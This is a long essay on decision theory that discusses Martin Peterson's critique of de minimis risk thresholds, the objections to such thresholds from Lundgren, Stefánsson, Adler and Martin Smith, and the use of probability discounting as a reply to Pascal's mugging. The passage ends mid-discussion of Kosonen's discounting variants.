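# Martin Peterson's critique of de minimis risk thresholds

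## What Peterson argued about ignoring small risks

The de minimis principle allows decision-makers to ignore risks that are small enough, called de minimis risks. Applying it requires a threshold, a probability below which a risk no longer counts. US regulators have used such thresholds for food additives and pesticides since the 1980s. In "What Is a De Minimis Risk?", a short paper published in the journal *Risk Management* in 2002, the philosopher Martin Peterson rejected three ways of setting the threshold and accepted a fourth.

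The de minimis principle departs from the standard method of handling small probabilities, which is to calculate an act's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of an operation with a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of one that kills a single person. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07. Every possible outcome is included in the sum, however improbable. A very improbable outcome usually adds little, but it can add a lot if it is bad enough.

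The term "de minimis" comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, give the example of stealing one cent, which is strictly speaking a theft, though no court should take up the case. US regulators borrowed the maxim because chemists had learned to detect hazardous substances at parts per billion or even per trillion, while statutes often set absolute requirements that, as Fiksel observed in *De Minimis Risk*, nobody could realistically meet. One such statute, the Delaney Clause, barred color additives that cause cancer in people or animals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to approve two dyes despite the clause and, according to the record in *Public Citizen v. Young*, claimed a de minimis exception for any lifetime risk below one in a million.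 The court rejected the exception in 1987, but when Congress rewrote the pesticide rules in 1996, a House committee report defined a negligible risk as a one-in-a-million lifetime risk.

Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient may accept a medicine with a high risk of side effects because the expected benefit is large enough, but nobody would call that risk de minimis. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) give this example in *Against the De Minimis Principle* and point out that applying the principle means excluding a risk before deliberation starts, and even from the risk analysis that precedes it. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, objects to considering a technology's risks apart from its benefits. That objection applies to ignoring risks but not to accepting them, since accepting a risk already involves considering the benefits.

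### What the threshold measures

Peterson's paper is best known today through its critics. This account relies on Lundgren and Stefánsson, who quote the paper's definitions with page numbers and then argue against the de minimis principle as a whole.

To keep his terminology simple, Peterson uses "risk" to mean only the probability of an unwanted event. His threshold therefore applies however severe the event is. Fiksel instead sets the threshold on expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. Professional risk analysts mostly use "risk" to mean expected harm, a usage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to an influential 1975 study of reactor safety.

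The two thresholds can give opposite verdicts. Take a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ (one in a hundred million) per reactor-year, a case that *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes from the literature on nuclear power. A probability threshold of one in a million per year removes it from consideration. Its expected harm is 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year, the same as a yearly chance of one in two thousand of killing somebody, and a threshold on expected harm could easily keep it in. Most disputes about small probabilities of very large losses concern cases of this kind, so it matters a good deal that Peterson's threshold takes no notice of severity. (He may have meant the limit to vary with the context. Lundgren and Stefánsson allow for that.)

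### Three thresholds that Peterson rejected

On what Peterson calls the specific-number view, a risk is de minimis if its probability is below some number N, such as 10⁻⁶. He objects that any such number is arbitrary, since there is no good reason to ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but worry about one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶.

The gap between those two figures is 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. In their later paper, Carter and Peterson call it absurd to take precautions against a one-in-19-billion lifetime risk of cancer from certain food additives, a risk about five times as large as the gap. So on the specific-number view, whether a risk counts at all depends on a difference that would itself be considered negligible. Experts have not agreed on a number either. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports that the most common proposals for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000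 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find.

A regulator could reasonably accept that a threshold is arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and drivers still do better with a posted limit than without one. Lundgren and Stefánsson say that a specific limit looks like a convention and gives no basis for settling what is de minimis. That seems right, but it is compatible with keeping the convention. Peterson's objection does defeat the stronger claim that one in a million is a discovered fact about which risks matter, so an agency that adopts the figure still has to justify it on other grounds.

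The non-detectability view counts a risk as de minimis if nobody can establish scientifically, even afterwards, whether it has materialized. Hansson quotes a 1996 position statement that reflects this view. In it, the Health Physics Society, a body of radiation-protection specialists, advised against numerical risk estimates for doses below 5 rem in one year or 10 rem over a lifetime, on the ground that no one could detect any harm at those levels.

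Peterson's reply borrows a thought experiment from Hansson (1999), in *The Moral Significance of Indetectable Effects*. Three substances each raise the risk of death by 0.5 percentage points, from different starting points. Hansson's 2004 restatement turns the deaths into cases of disease and has 1,000 people exposed to each substance:

| Substance | Disease | Rate without exposure | Rate with exposure | Cases among 1,000 people |
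|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a rare liver cancer | about 0% | 0.5% | 5, all caused by A |
| B | leukemia | 1.0% | 1.5% | 15, about 5 caused by B |
| C | lung cancer | 10.0% | 10.5% | 105, about 5 caused by C |

Doctors can identify the victims of A because almost nobody gets that cancer otherwise. With B, they can see an excess of leukemia but can't tell which five of the fifteen patients would have stayed healthy. With C, they see nothing unusual, since 105 cases of lung cancer in a group of that size is well within the range of chance. Under the non-detectability view, a regulator would act on A and ignore C, although each substance has made about five people ill and the only difference between them is how common the disease already was.

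Hansson's numbers slightly overstate how detectable B's effect is. With an expected 10 cases among 1,000 people, chance alone would produce 15 or more about one time in twelve, which falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. This error helps the argument, because it shows that detectability depends on the number of people studied as well as the background rate. If 100,000 people were exposed to each substance, each person's risk would be the same, but the extra cases would stand out clearly. Even for C, the 500 additional lung cancers would be more than five times the ordinary random variation. Neither the number of people studied nor the background rate has any obvious bearing on whether the risk to a given person deserves attention.

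The view would also allow some large risks to be ignored. By Hansson's rule of thumb, epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is at least about 10% of the existing rate. The lifetime risk of dying from one of the more common diseases, such as coronary disease, is around 10%. Even the most sensitive studies could therefore miss an added lifetime risk of death of one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times the FDA's limit. People often know about effects they cannot measure, so a risk may be worth regulating even if nobody can measure it. In Hansson's example, someone pours a little hot water into a lake. No thermometer will register the change, but we know from elementary physics that the lake is warmer.

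Under the **natural-occurrence view**, a risk that people create is de minimis if its probability does not exceed the natural occurrence of the same type of risk. The idea applies most readily to radiation protection, because everyone receives some radiation from rocks and from space. In 1978 Alvin Weinberg and a co-author proposed setting exposure limits by the standard deviation of natural background radiation, roughly the amount by which the background differs from place to place. They reasoned that people in high-background areas show no detectable excess of disease, so a small addition should be acceptable. This reasoning relies on the non-detectability view and has the same problem. The proposal implies that a lifetime cancer risk of about 10⁻⁴ is de minimis, a hundred times the figure the FDA later used.

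Peterson has two main objections to using natural risk levels as the threshold. First, some natural risks are plainly worth worrying about, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses. If natural radon is dangerous, an artificial source that matches it is dangerous too. Second, many risks have no natural counterpart. The natural rate for a newly invented chemical is zero, so the view implies either that no risk from the chemical is small enough to ignore or that the question has no answer. Peterson also notes that natural things are not always good. Lundgren and Stefánsson add David Hume's point that how things are does not by itself imply how anyone ought to act.

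Per Sandin, a Swedish philosopher who has written with Peterson, later argued that a more careful definition of "natural" would not answer these objections. He doubts that the distinction between natural and unnatural holds up, but he maintains that the appeal to nature fails even if it does. Sandin discusses the view in the context of the difference between disregarding a risk and accepting it, and the appeal to nature does seem to overlook that difference. People put up with background radiation largely because they cannot avoid it, which may show that they accept the risk or are resigned to it. But that gives them no reason to disregard a similar risk that they can avoid. For example, a homeowner who can cheaply ventilate a basement full of radon has good reason to take the radon into account.

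### A limit with no sharp edge

After rejecting these three, Peterson concludes that "de minimis" is a vague term. He still holds that there is a limit below which risks are negligible, but not a precise one. Lundgren and Stefánsson call this the vague-number view and note how close it is to the specific-number view he had just rejected.

A vague term has clear cases on either side and unclear ones in between. For example, some people are definitely tall and others definitely are not, but no exact height separates them. Peterson thinks probabilities work similarly. He writes that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹², one in a trillion, is "truly negligible" (p. 53). Other risks are clearly *de manifestis*, too large for anyone to set aside. A lifetime risk of 10⁻⁶ falls in the unclear region between them, and he suggests this is why people have found it so hard to agree about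 it.

The view deals neatly with the puzzle about 1.0 and 1.00001 in a million, since a difference that small never takes a risk from clearly negligible to clearly serious. It also leaves the principle usable. Someone who wants to ignore a risk has only to be confident that it lies well below the unclear region, and Carter and Peterson later make a related point, that the principle does not require anyone to know the exact frequency of an event. An expert's judgment that the probability is under the limit will do. (They go on to ask how sure the expert has to be, which turns out to be a hard question.)

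It is less clear that vagueness explains the disagreement over one in a million. Most people hesitate over a borderline case of "tall", or say that it depends what one means, but the parties to the regulatory dispute did not hesitate. The FDA was confident about 10⁻⁶, and Weinberg's proposal came out at 10⁻⁴. That looks more like a disagreement about what a threshold is for, or how much safety is worth, than shared uncertainty about where a concept's boundary lies. Peterson's account may still be true of the concept, but it gives little help to a regulator who has to decide about a risk between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, a range that spans a factor of a million.

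### Peterson's continued support for the principle

Peterson argued against a set of bad accounts of where the threshold lies. He did not reject every threshold, though the paper is often cited as if he had. The mistake is easy to make because he spends so much of his effort arguing against thresholds, and because Lundgren and Stefánsson use his arguments to reach their own conclusion that the de minimis principle has no place in rational decision making.

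Peterson later cited his 2002 paper as a defense of the view that sufficiently improbable risks should be ignored, which ought to settle the matter. The citation appears in a 2014 discussion by Carter and Peterson of the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a serious enough threat justifies protective action before the science is conclusive. They report as "widely accepted" the claim that any reasonable version of this rule must include a de minimis principle, because almost any activity might conceivably lead to disaster and a rule with no lower limit would forbid far too much. A footnote lists writers who defend the claim, beginning with Peterson for the 2002 paper.

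His attitude to the precautionary principle itself is less clear. Carter and Peterson describe *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (2002), which Peterson wrote with Sandin and colleagues, as a defense of the principle. But four years later Peterson published an article titled "The precautionary principle is incoherent". Whether or not he changed his mind, his argument about thresholds is unaffected, because someone who gives up the precautionary principle can still ignore negligible risks.

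### A rule applied before the choice

In his doctoral thesis, *Transformative Decision Rules Foundations and Applications*, Peterson classifies the de minimis principle as a transformative decision rule, his term for a rule that changes the description of a decision problem. Such a rule may alter the list of available acts or possible states of the world, or change the probabilities or values attached to them. A second rule, such as maximizing expected value, then selects an act based on the resulting description. The principle of insufficient reason is another transformative rule. It assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when no evidence favors one over another.

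Suppose a dye brings a certain benefit worth 1 unit and carries a 10⁻⁷ probability of a harm worth 20 million units. Its expected value is 1 − 2 = −1. Not using the dye has an expected value of 0, so someone who maximizes expected value will reject it. If that person first applies a de minimis rule with a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the harm is removed from the description of the decision. The dye then has an expected value of 1, and the same person, still maximizing expected value, approves it.

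On this account, someone who accepts the de minimis principle can be as committed to maximizing expected value as someone who rejects it. They disagree about what should go into the calculation, and the person who accepts the principle has to justify leaving out small risks without relying on the calculation that follows.

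## Whether any threshold for ignoring risks can be defended

Lundgren and Stefánsson think nobody can supply that justification. They agree with Peterson about the three thresholds he rejected, but argue that his own vague limit also fails, along with any other limit below which risks get special treatment.

They begin with the number of people exposed. Some writers have treated probabilities below 10⁻⁴ as de minimis, which Lundgren and Stefánsson consider an obvious mistake. That limit looks less mistaken in a community of 100 people, where a lifetime risk of death of 10⁻⁴ each means an expected 0.01 deaths. Peterson's own example of a negligible risk, 10⁻¹², would kill about 100 million people in a world of 10²⁰. The number of people exposed makes no difference to any one of them, but it matters to whoever decides on behalf of them all. So no single limit, sharp or vague, can suit every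 decision, and they amend Peterson's view to let the context determine where the vague limit lies.

### Who should apply the rule

The amended view leads to a dilemma, because the same risk can belong to several contexts at once. Suppose a chemical gives each of ten million people an independent 10⁻⁶ chance of dying from it, and a risk of that size counts as de minimis whenever it falls on a thousand people or fewer. The national regulator can't ignore the chemical, since the expected number of deaths is ten and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. But if the country is divided into 10,000 towns of 1,000 people, each with its own safety board, each board finds a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone in town will die, applies the rule correctly and ignores the chemical. The expected number of deaths nationwide is still ten.

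Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that if the towns should apply the de minimis rule, it permits them to ignore a nearly certain death, although it was meant only for risks that would almost surely make no difference. If the rule should be applied at the level of the whole population, the regulator also has to include future people and allow for all the other chemicals that companies will introduce in the meantime, which nobody can do. If decision-makers may choose the level, the rule gives contradictory advice.

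The worry about accumulation is older than this argument. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, warned that the total risk regulators ignore can be much larger than the threshold they announce. For example, if someone ate 500 food additives that each carried a lifetime risk just under 10⁻⁶, their combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000. Risks also accumulate over time. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, counts the "100-year flood" among the de minimis cutoffs in US regulation. Engineers design many levees to hold back a flood of that size, which has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year, and disregard larger ones. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one larger flood is about 26%.

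Mumpower thought thresholds seemed likely in most cases to do some good, or at least no harm, and did not conclude that regulators should give them up. Mumpower recommended judging a threshold by all the risks that build up under it, since any single use of it may look reasonable. Applying a threshold to the most exposed person also gives regulators some protection against the worst results. Adler reports that the Environmental Protection Agency does this with its one-in-a-million test for air pollutants. Everyone else's risk is no higher, and usually lower, so the expected number of deaths should be well below one per million people.

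The second half of the dilemma counts less against calculating expected value than against using thresholds. Both require guesses about the future, but expected losses add up in a way that thresholds do not. Suppose preventing a death is worth $6 million and a filter that removes the chemical costs $5 per person. A town board compares a cost of $5,000 with a benefit of 0.001 × $6 million = $6,000 and buys the filter. The national regulator compares $50 million with $60 million and does the same. If the harms don't interact, each board can get the right answer without knowing what the other boards are doing or which chemicals will come next. A board that relies on a threshold can't, so the dilemma is a real objection to thresholds.

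This argument does not depend on the limit being sharp, so it applies to Peterson's vague limit too. Lundgren and Stefánsson also direct it at milder rules, which treat small risks differently without ignoring them entirely. It has less force against those rules, because a town board that gave the chemical a quick review might still notice that the filter was cheap.

### Two paints for a playground

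Their other main objection concerns only rules that ignore small risks completely. Suppose options A and B have the same costs and benefits, except that B carries a risk below the threshold. The numbers rank the outcomes from better to worse, and the third state is the improbable one in which B does harm:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

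Someone who ignores the third state has to rank A and B as equally good. But A is at least as good as B in every state and better in the third, which could occur. The ranking therefore violates **statewise dominance**, the principle that an act like A should be preferred to one like B. Lundgren and Stefánsson hold that no good rule for handling risk can violate this principle.

A defender could reply that nobody in practice knows that one option dominates another. One response is to imagine a risk analyst whose job is to rank paints for a playground by health risk alone. One paint contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition, and the other does not. State 3 is the possibility that a child with the condition comes to play there. If the probability of this is low enough, an analyst who follows the rule will report that the paints are equally safe. By the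 same reasoning, the analyst could pass over a safety measure that costs nothing.

The example depends on the analyst's narrow instructions. A committee that also considered price and durability would rarely find two paints that matched in every other respect. Still, the example shows that the rule sometimes gives the wrong answer to an easy question.

Making the limit vague doesn't help Peterson answer the dominance objection, because the probability of the third state can be as far below the unclear region as anyone likes. The objection's force depends on how he wants people to treat a risk once it counts as de minimis. If they remove it from the description of the decision, as they would under the transformative rule in his thesis, A and B are ranked equally. Someone who used his vague limit only to decide which risks deserve a full analysis would avoid the dominance objection, but would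 still face the dilemma about towns and countries.

### Cutoffs as a way to save effort

Matthew Adler, a law professor, defends thresholds only for people with limited time and brainpower. He first imagines a policymaker who has a probability for every possible outcome and can calculate instantly at no cost. For any outcome with probability *p*, the expected welfare of a policy is

*p* × (expected welfare if the outcome occurs) + (1 − *p*) × (expected welfare if it does not).

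As *p* falls, the first term gradually loses weight but never drops out. A policymaker who used a cutoff would sometimes choose a policy with lower expected welfare, and the cutoff would not save this policymaker any effort.

Adler finds little more support for cutoffs in moral theories based on rights. If you play Russian roulette with somebody for thrills, using a bomb that has a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding, and it explodes, you have surely wronged the victim, however small the risk was. Ordinary driving also exposes other people to a small risk of death, and a theory of rights has to permit it. Adler suggests that the right should give way when the benefits are large enough. That would allow driving and still condemn the bomb, whereas a probability threshold would excuse both.

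Policymakers can't perform the ideal calculation. For instance, there are infinitely many possible curves relating the dose of a chemical to its effect, and an analyst has to leave most of them out. A cutoff can also be used to screen risks, so that only those above it get a full analysis. Adler accepts that saving effort in these ways could justify some cutoffs, but he thinks nobody knows how to identify which ones. To find out whether a shortcut is worth taking, one would have to compare its result with that of the full calculation, which is the work the shortcut was meant to avoid. He also warns that many ignored outcomes may together be fairly likely, in which case leaving them out could badly distort the estimate.

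This problem seems less serious for an agency that makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times. It could analyze a sample of chemicals in full and see how often the cutoff would have changed the decision. That wouldn't show that the cutoff was the best possible one, but it could expose a bad one. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply to the argument that thresholds save effort by noting that a threshold saves none if regulators must apply it to the whole population over time. Their reply works against a threshold meant to identify which risks truly don't matter. A screening test has a more modest purpose, and an agency can tolerate some errors in it if they are rare and do little harm.

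Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle from a risk analysis perspective. They suggest that the dispute may partly reflect different ideas of what risk is. Most of the debate has treated risk as a matter of probability, but they also consider approaches that focus on uncertainty. An example from Lundgren and Stefánsson shows why this could matter. You might assign a probability of 0.5 to heads for a coin you have excellent evidence is fair, and also for a coin you know has either two heads or two tails. The first probability rests on far better evidence. An analyst might likewise agree to ignore a tiny probability only if the evidence for it is strong.

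In their reply, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) say that parts of their argument needed clarification, and they restate the choice between applying the principle locally and globally. They had already argued in their original paper that strong evidence would not remove the difficulty. That seems correct for the chemical, since about ten people would still die even if we knew for certain that each person's risk was 10⁻⁶. Requiring good evidence guards against the different mistake of ignoring a risk because a poorly supported estimate is low.

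### Abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones

Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, keeps the threshold but applies it to abnormality instead of probability. On his account, people may ignore a possibility if it would be sufficiently abnormal, meaning that it would call for a special explanation. He calls this kind of risk "normic". Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, quote his example of a bus ride that normally takes no more than twenty minutes. If it takes longer, there must be some explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. But if your opponent at poker has a better hand than yours, you have just been unlucky. Lottery results are also a matter of luck. Each ticket is as normal a winner as any other, so long odds alone never make a result abnormal.

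Smith gives each possible state a degree of abnormality, which is zero for the most normal states and rises with the amount of explanation a state would need. The decision-maker sets aside the states above a threshold and maximizes expected value over the rest, using ordinary probabilities. Smith also allows the decision-maker to maximize expected value over every state. An act is permissible if it comes out best by either method, so a decision-maker may ignore an abnormal risk but never has to.

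One attraction of the theory is that it avoids an inconsistency in probability thresholds. Suppose a house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, divided equally between two types, and the threshold is 1 in 15,000. Each type has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the owner can ignore them separately but not together. The theory instead uses degrees of abnormality, and the degree for "one type or the other" is the lower of the two types' degrees, so if both types are abnormal enough to ignore, so is asbestos of either type.

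Because of the same feature, the theory would reach the same verdict on the chemical for the towns and the country, but that verdict might be wrong. If each resident's death from the chemical would be too abnormal to count, then so would the death of at least one resident somewhere in the country, even though that is practically certain. A defender of the theory could say that a known hazard of this kind works like a lottery, so a death would need no special explanation and nobody could ignore it. That sounds right for the chemical, but the theory's verdicts would then depend heavily on which hazards resemble lotteries, and Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that this resemblance tracks what matters to a decision. They also describe a case in which cancer depends on a condition that is abnormal but common. In that case, the theory could allow people to ignore a high probability that somebody will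 die.

The philosophers Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have criticized normic risk on similar grounds, arguing that risks "add up". Smith (2026), in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk*, replies that a different interpretation of what makes a risk maximal would let the theory avoid their criticisms to some extent.

### The dispute over Smith's theory

Lundgren and Stefánsson make three objections. The first uses the playground example again. If the child's condition is abnormal enough, the theory treats the harmful and harmless paints as equally good. Smith notes that this would be a problem for any de minimis rule and offers two answers. One is to accept the result, because if we may ignore a state, we may also treat options that differ only in that state as equivalent. The other is to break ties by ordinary expected value, which would favor the harmless paint and ensure that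 nobody chooses a dominated option.

The tie-breaker restores dominance, but a very small change to the example makes it useless. If the harmful paint is one cent cheaper, the two options no longer tie once the abnormal state is ignored, and the theory again permits a committee to save a cent by exposing a child to a risk of cancer.

The second objection concerns precautions that cost little compared with the harm they prevent. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a theory based on abnormality could permit people to ignore Addison's disease and hypothyroidism, abnormal conditions that can kill if untreated but have inexpensive treatments. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Once a patient has symptoms, the absence of the disease may need more explanation than its presence. For diseases without early symptoms, he imagines wondering, as he books a trip abroad, whether he has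 Lyme disease. He thinks he could reasonably ignore the possibility if he has no rash and knows of no tick bite.

Few people would disagree about the trip, but little is at stake in it. The objection is more troubling when a cheap test could prevent serious harm in somebody with no symptoms. The theory would allow a doctor to order the test, since it always permits calculating expected value in the ordinary way. The objection is that it might also allow the doctor not to think about the disease at all.

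The third objection is that the most severe risks may also be the most abnormal. Radon is common in some buildings, but extreme levels are unusual and much more dangerous. According to Smith, a homeowner couldn't ignore the possibility of a high reading just because levels are low on average, since that wouldn't make a high reading abnormal in the relevant sense. If tests had found the building materials safe, a high level would need explaining and might be ignorable. This is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with his answer about Lyme disease. He treats the disease as abnormal in someone with no symptoms or known risk factors, but doesn't treat a high radon level as abnormal in an untested building. Perhaps the difference is that Lyme disease requires an unnoticed tick bite, whereas some radon is to be expected. Smith would need to say much more about explanation before a regulator could apply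 his theory to a new hazard.

Smith concedes that his theory can classify extremely severe possibilities as de minimis, and he thinks it should. He borrows a case from the philosopher D. Balfour in which a shopper is choosing between two grocery stores. The route to the cheaper store passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, disrupting urgent negotiations and so causing a nuclear war. If the difference in probability is 10⁻¹⁵ and the war would kill eight billion people, the expected loss is 0.000008 deaths, or $48 at $6 million per death. That could easily exceed the difference in the price of the groceries, in which case someone who maximizes expected value would have to drive to the more expensive store to avoid the risk of war.

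In their original paper, Lundgren and Stefánsson chose not to discuss the arguments for ignoring small probabilities, because they considered the flaws in the de minimis principle serious enough to rule it out regardless. But the shopper's detour looks like a flaw in the alternative, and it is hard to reject one theory for its absurd implications without checking whether the other has them too.

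## Ignoring small probabilities as a reply to Pascal's mugging

The shopper's detour is a mild case. Someone who maximizes expected value may also have to hand money to any stranger who makes a large enough promise or threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, where he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. Even with three arrows, the number would be a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than seven trillion levels high.

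The threat is hard to believe, but its description is short, and Yudkowsky was considering theories on which a hypothesis becomes less probable as its description gets longer. An extra arrow in the notation for the number of victims adds almost nothing to the description but makes the number enormously larger. The number of victims can therefore grow faster than the probability of the threat falls. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculated this way, since anyone could override its other goals with a single sentence. He wondered whether he himself just ignored small enough probabilities, and said he had no satisfactory answer.

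In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retold the story with easier numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal puts the probability of this at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The expected value of paying is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

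Pascal could have answered that larger promises are less credible. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports two such replies. Peter Baumann thinks the probability that the mugger will deliver should fall faster than the promised reward grows, and Robin Hanson would lower it because so few people can control the fate of so many others. Kosonen points out that Hanson's reason is weaker when the mugger offers to extend Pascal's own life, since having great control over one's own future is less surprising.

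Probability discounting gives a simpler answer by treating probabilities below a threshold as zero and then maximizing expected value. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the mugger's offer is worth 0 × 10¹⁸ − 1 = −1, and promising more doesn't raise that value.

### Where the thresholds come from

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed neglecting very small probabilities in response to a puzzle he had raised the year before, now known as the St. Petersburg paradox. In the usual version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes *n* flips. Each possible length of the game adds (½)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value. There is no limit to the length, so the expected value is infinite, but Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

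In 1777, Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000. By the mortality tables of his time, that was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, and a healthy man of that age gives it no thought. Condorcet's figure was 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero however much is at stake. He sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of flipping fifty tails in a row, but thinks people can reasonably choose different ones.

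The choice of threshold makes little difference to the St. Petersburg game, which is worth about $13 under Buffon's threshold, where 13 possible outcomes remain, and about $50 under Monton's, where 50 remain. It matters much more in Pascal's case. He thought the chance that the mugger had magic powers was one in a quadrillion, which is above Monton's threshold. The figure fell below the threshold only because he also doubted that the mugger would use those powers as promised. If he had trusted magicians to keep their word, Monton's threshold would not have allowed him to ignore the mugger's offer.

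Nicholas J. J. Smith (not the Martin Smith of the normic theory) defended a more flexible version in 2014, without naming a specific threshold. His principle is that every lottery in every decision has some probability threshold below which a person need not consider the outcomes, and this threshold can vary from case to case. Decision theory already requires people to ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. He argues that nobody can be required to follow this rule with infinite precision, so people must also be allowed to ignore probabilities slightly above zero.

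Some people who advise donors also defend thresholds. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses such a rule, which the organization included among the decision theories in a tool for building a donation portfolio.

### Peterson's own discussion

Peterson's 2002 paper appeared five years before Yudkowsky's post, so any bearing it has on the mugging must be inferred. The inference is fairly direct for Yudkowsky's version, in which the stranger threatens deaths. Those deaths are a risk in Peterson's sense, and most people would put their probability far below the 10⁻¹² that Peterson called truly negligible. Bostrom's mugger offers a benefit, so Peterson would have to extend his account from risks to gains to cover that case.

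Peterson discusses the general idea under the heading "Ignore Small Probabilities?" in *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He is more critical of it there than you would expect from his 2002 paper. He says Hume's point about "is" and "ought" counts against Buffon, since men of 56 may be wrong to ignore a risk. The same objection seems to apply to Peterson's own evidence that 10⁻¹² is negligible, which was that nobody seems to doubt it. He also points out that a deck of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. Every order is improbable enough to ignore, yet each shuffle produces one.

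Peterson objects that Nicholas Smith's argument about precision shows at most that people *may* ignore small probabilities. Someone could accept this principle and, without violating it, still consider every outcome and pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game. To rule this out, Nicholas Smith would have to show that people *must* ignore small probabilities. Peterson thinks that is harder to defend, especially in a game where anyone can work out the exact odds. The same objection applies to Pascal's mugging, though it matters less to someone who only wants to show that keeping the wallet is permissible.

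The discussion does not cite the 2002 paper or ask whether a vague limit would help.

### A jump of a billion units

Peterson's complaint about arbitrary numbers becomes more serious when the stakes are this high. If the prize is worth 10¹⁵ units and the threshold is just above 10⁻⁶, a 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ chance of the prize counts for nothing, while a 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶ chance counts for about a billion units. In an ordinary expected value calculation, the two chances differ by only 10,000 units.

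A vague limit sets no exact probability at which the value jumps. But a 10⁻¹² chance of the prize is still worth nothing, and a 10⁻⁴ chance, clearly above the limit, is worth 100 billion units, so the value has to rise somewhere in between. If it rises all at once, vagueness only prevents anyone from saying where. If it rises gradually, probabilities in the unclear region must count at less than their full weight. At half weight, for example, a 10⁻⁹ chance of the prize would be worth 500,000 units. That would remove the jump, but a vague limit doesn't determine the weights, and a rule that gives small probabilities partial weight no longer ignores them.

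Lara Buchak's theory, which Peterson describes in his entry, assigns weights to probabilities. One of the weighting functions she considers squares the probability of a gain, so a 1 in 8 chance counts as 1 in 64. Bostrom's mugger could overcome this by promising more than 10³² happy days. Peterson notes that Buchak also has to assume that some probabilities are too small to make a difference.

A threshold of either kind also does not stop a mugger whom Pascal finds a little more believable. If Pascal gives the promise of 10¹⁸ happy days a probability of 1 in 100,000, its expected value is 10¹³ happy days, and he pays. Kosonen concludes that no threshold excludes all and only the objectionable choices, although making it vague may help somewhat. Raising the threshold to stop more muggers would also exclude ordinary precautions. A driver who applied Buffon's threshold to each trip would never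 wear a seatbelt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing one is reasonable, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

### Dividing up the outcomes

The problem with the two types of asbestos also arises with prizes. Suppose a ticket's 10⁻⁵ chance of winning is divided equally among a hundred prizes, so that each has a probability of 10⁻⁷. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, someone who lists the prizes separately will ignore every one and treat the ticket as worthless. Peterson's deck of cards raises the same problem.

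Treating two outcomes as the same when the person has no preference between them solves the problem for a hundred equally good prizes, but not if each prize is worth slightly more than the last. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that theories which ignore states with probabilities below a threshold can't avoid this dependence on how the possibilities are divided.

Kosonen compares several versions of discounting, and one example separates most of them. The threshold is 3%, and the column headings give the probability of each state:

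| Option | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is at least as good as A in every state and better in the second. *Naive discounting* ignores outcomes with probabilities below the threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to one. For A, it drops the 1% chance of $100, which leaves an expected value of 0.50/0.99 × $10 = $5.05. For B, it drops a 2% chance of $100, which leaves 0.49/0.98 × $10 = $5, so it ranks A higher even though A is the worse option.

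*Lexical discounting* uses ordinary expected value to break ties, as Martin Smith suggested for the playground paints. But A and B don't tie, so this doesn't correct the mistake.

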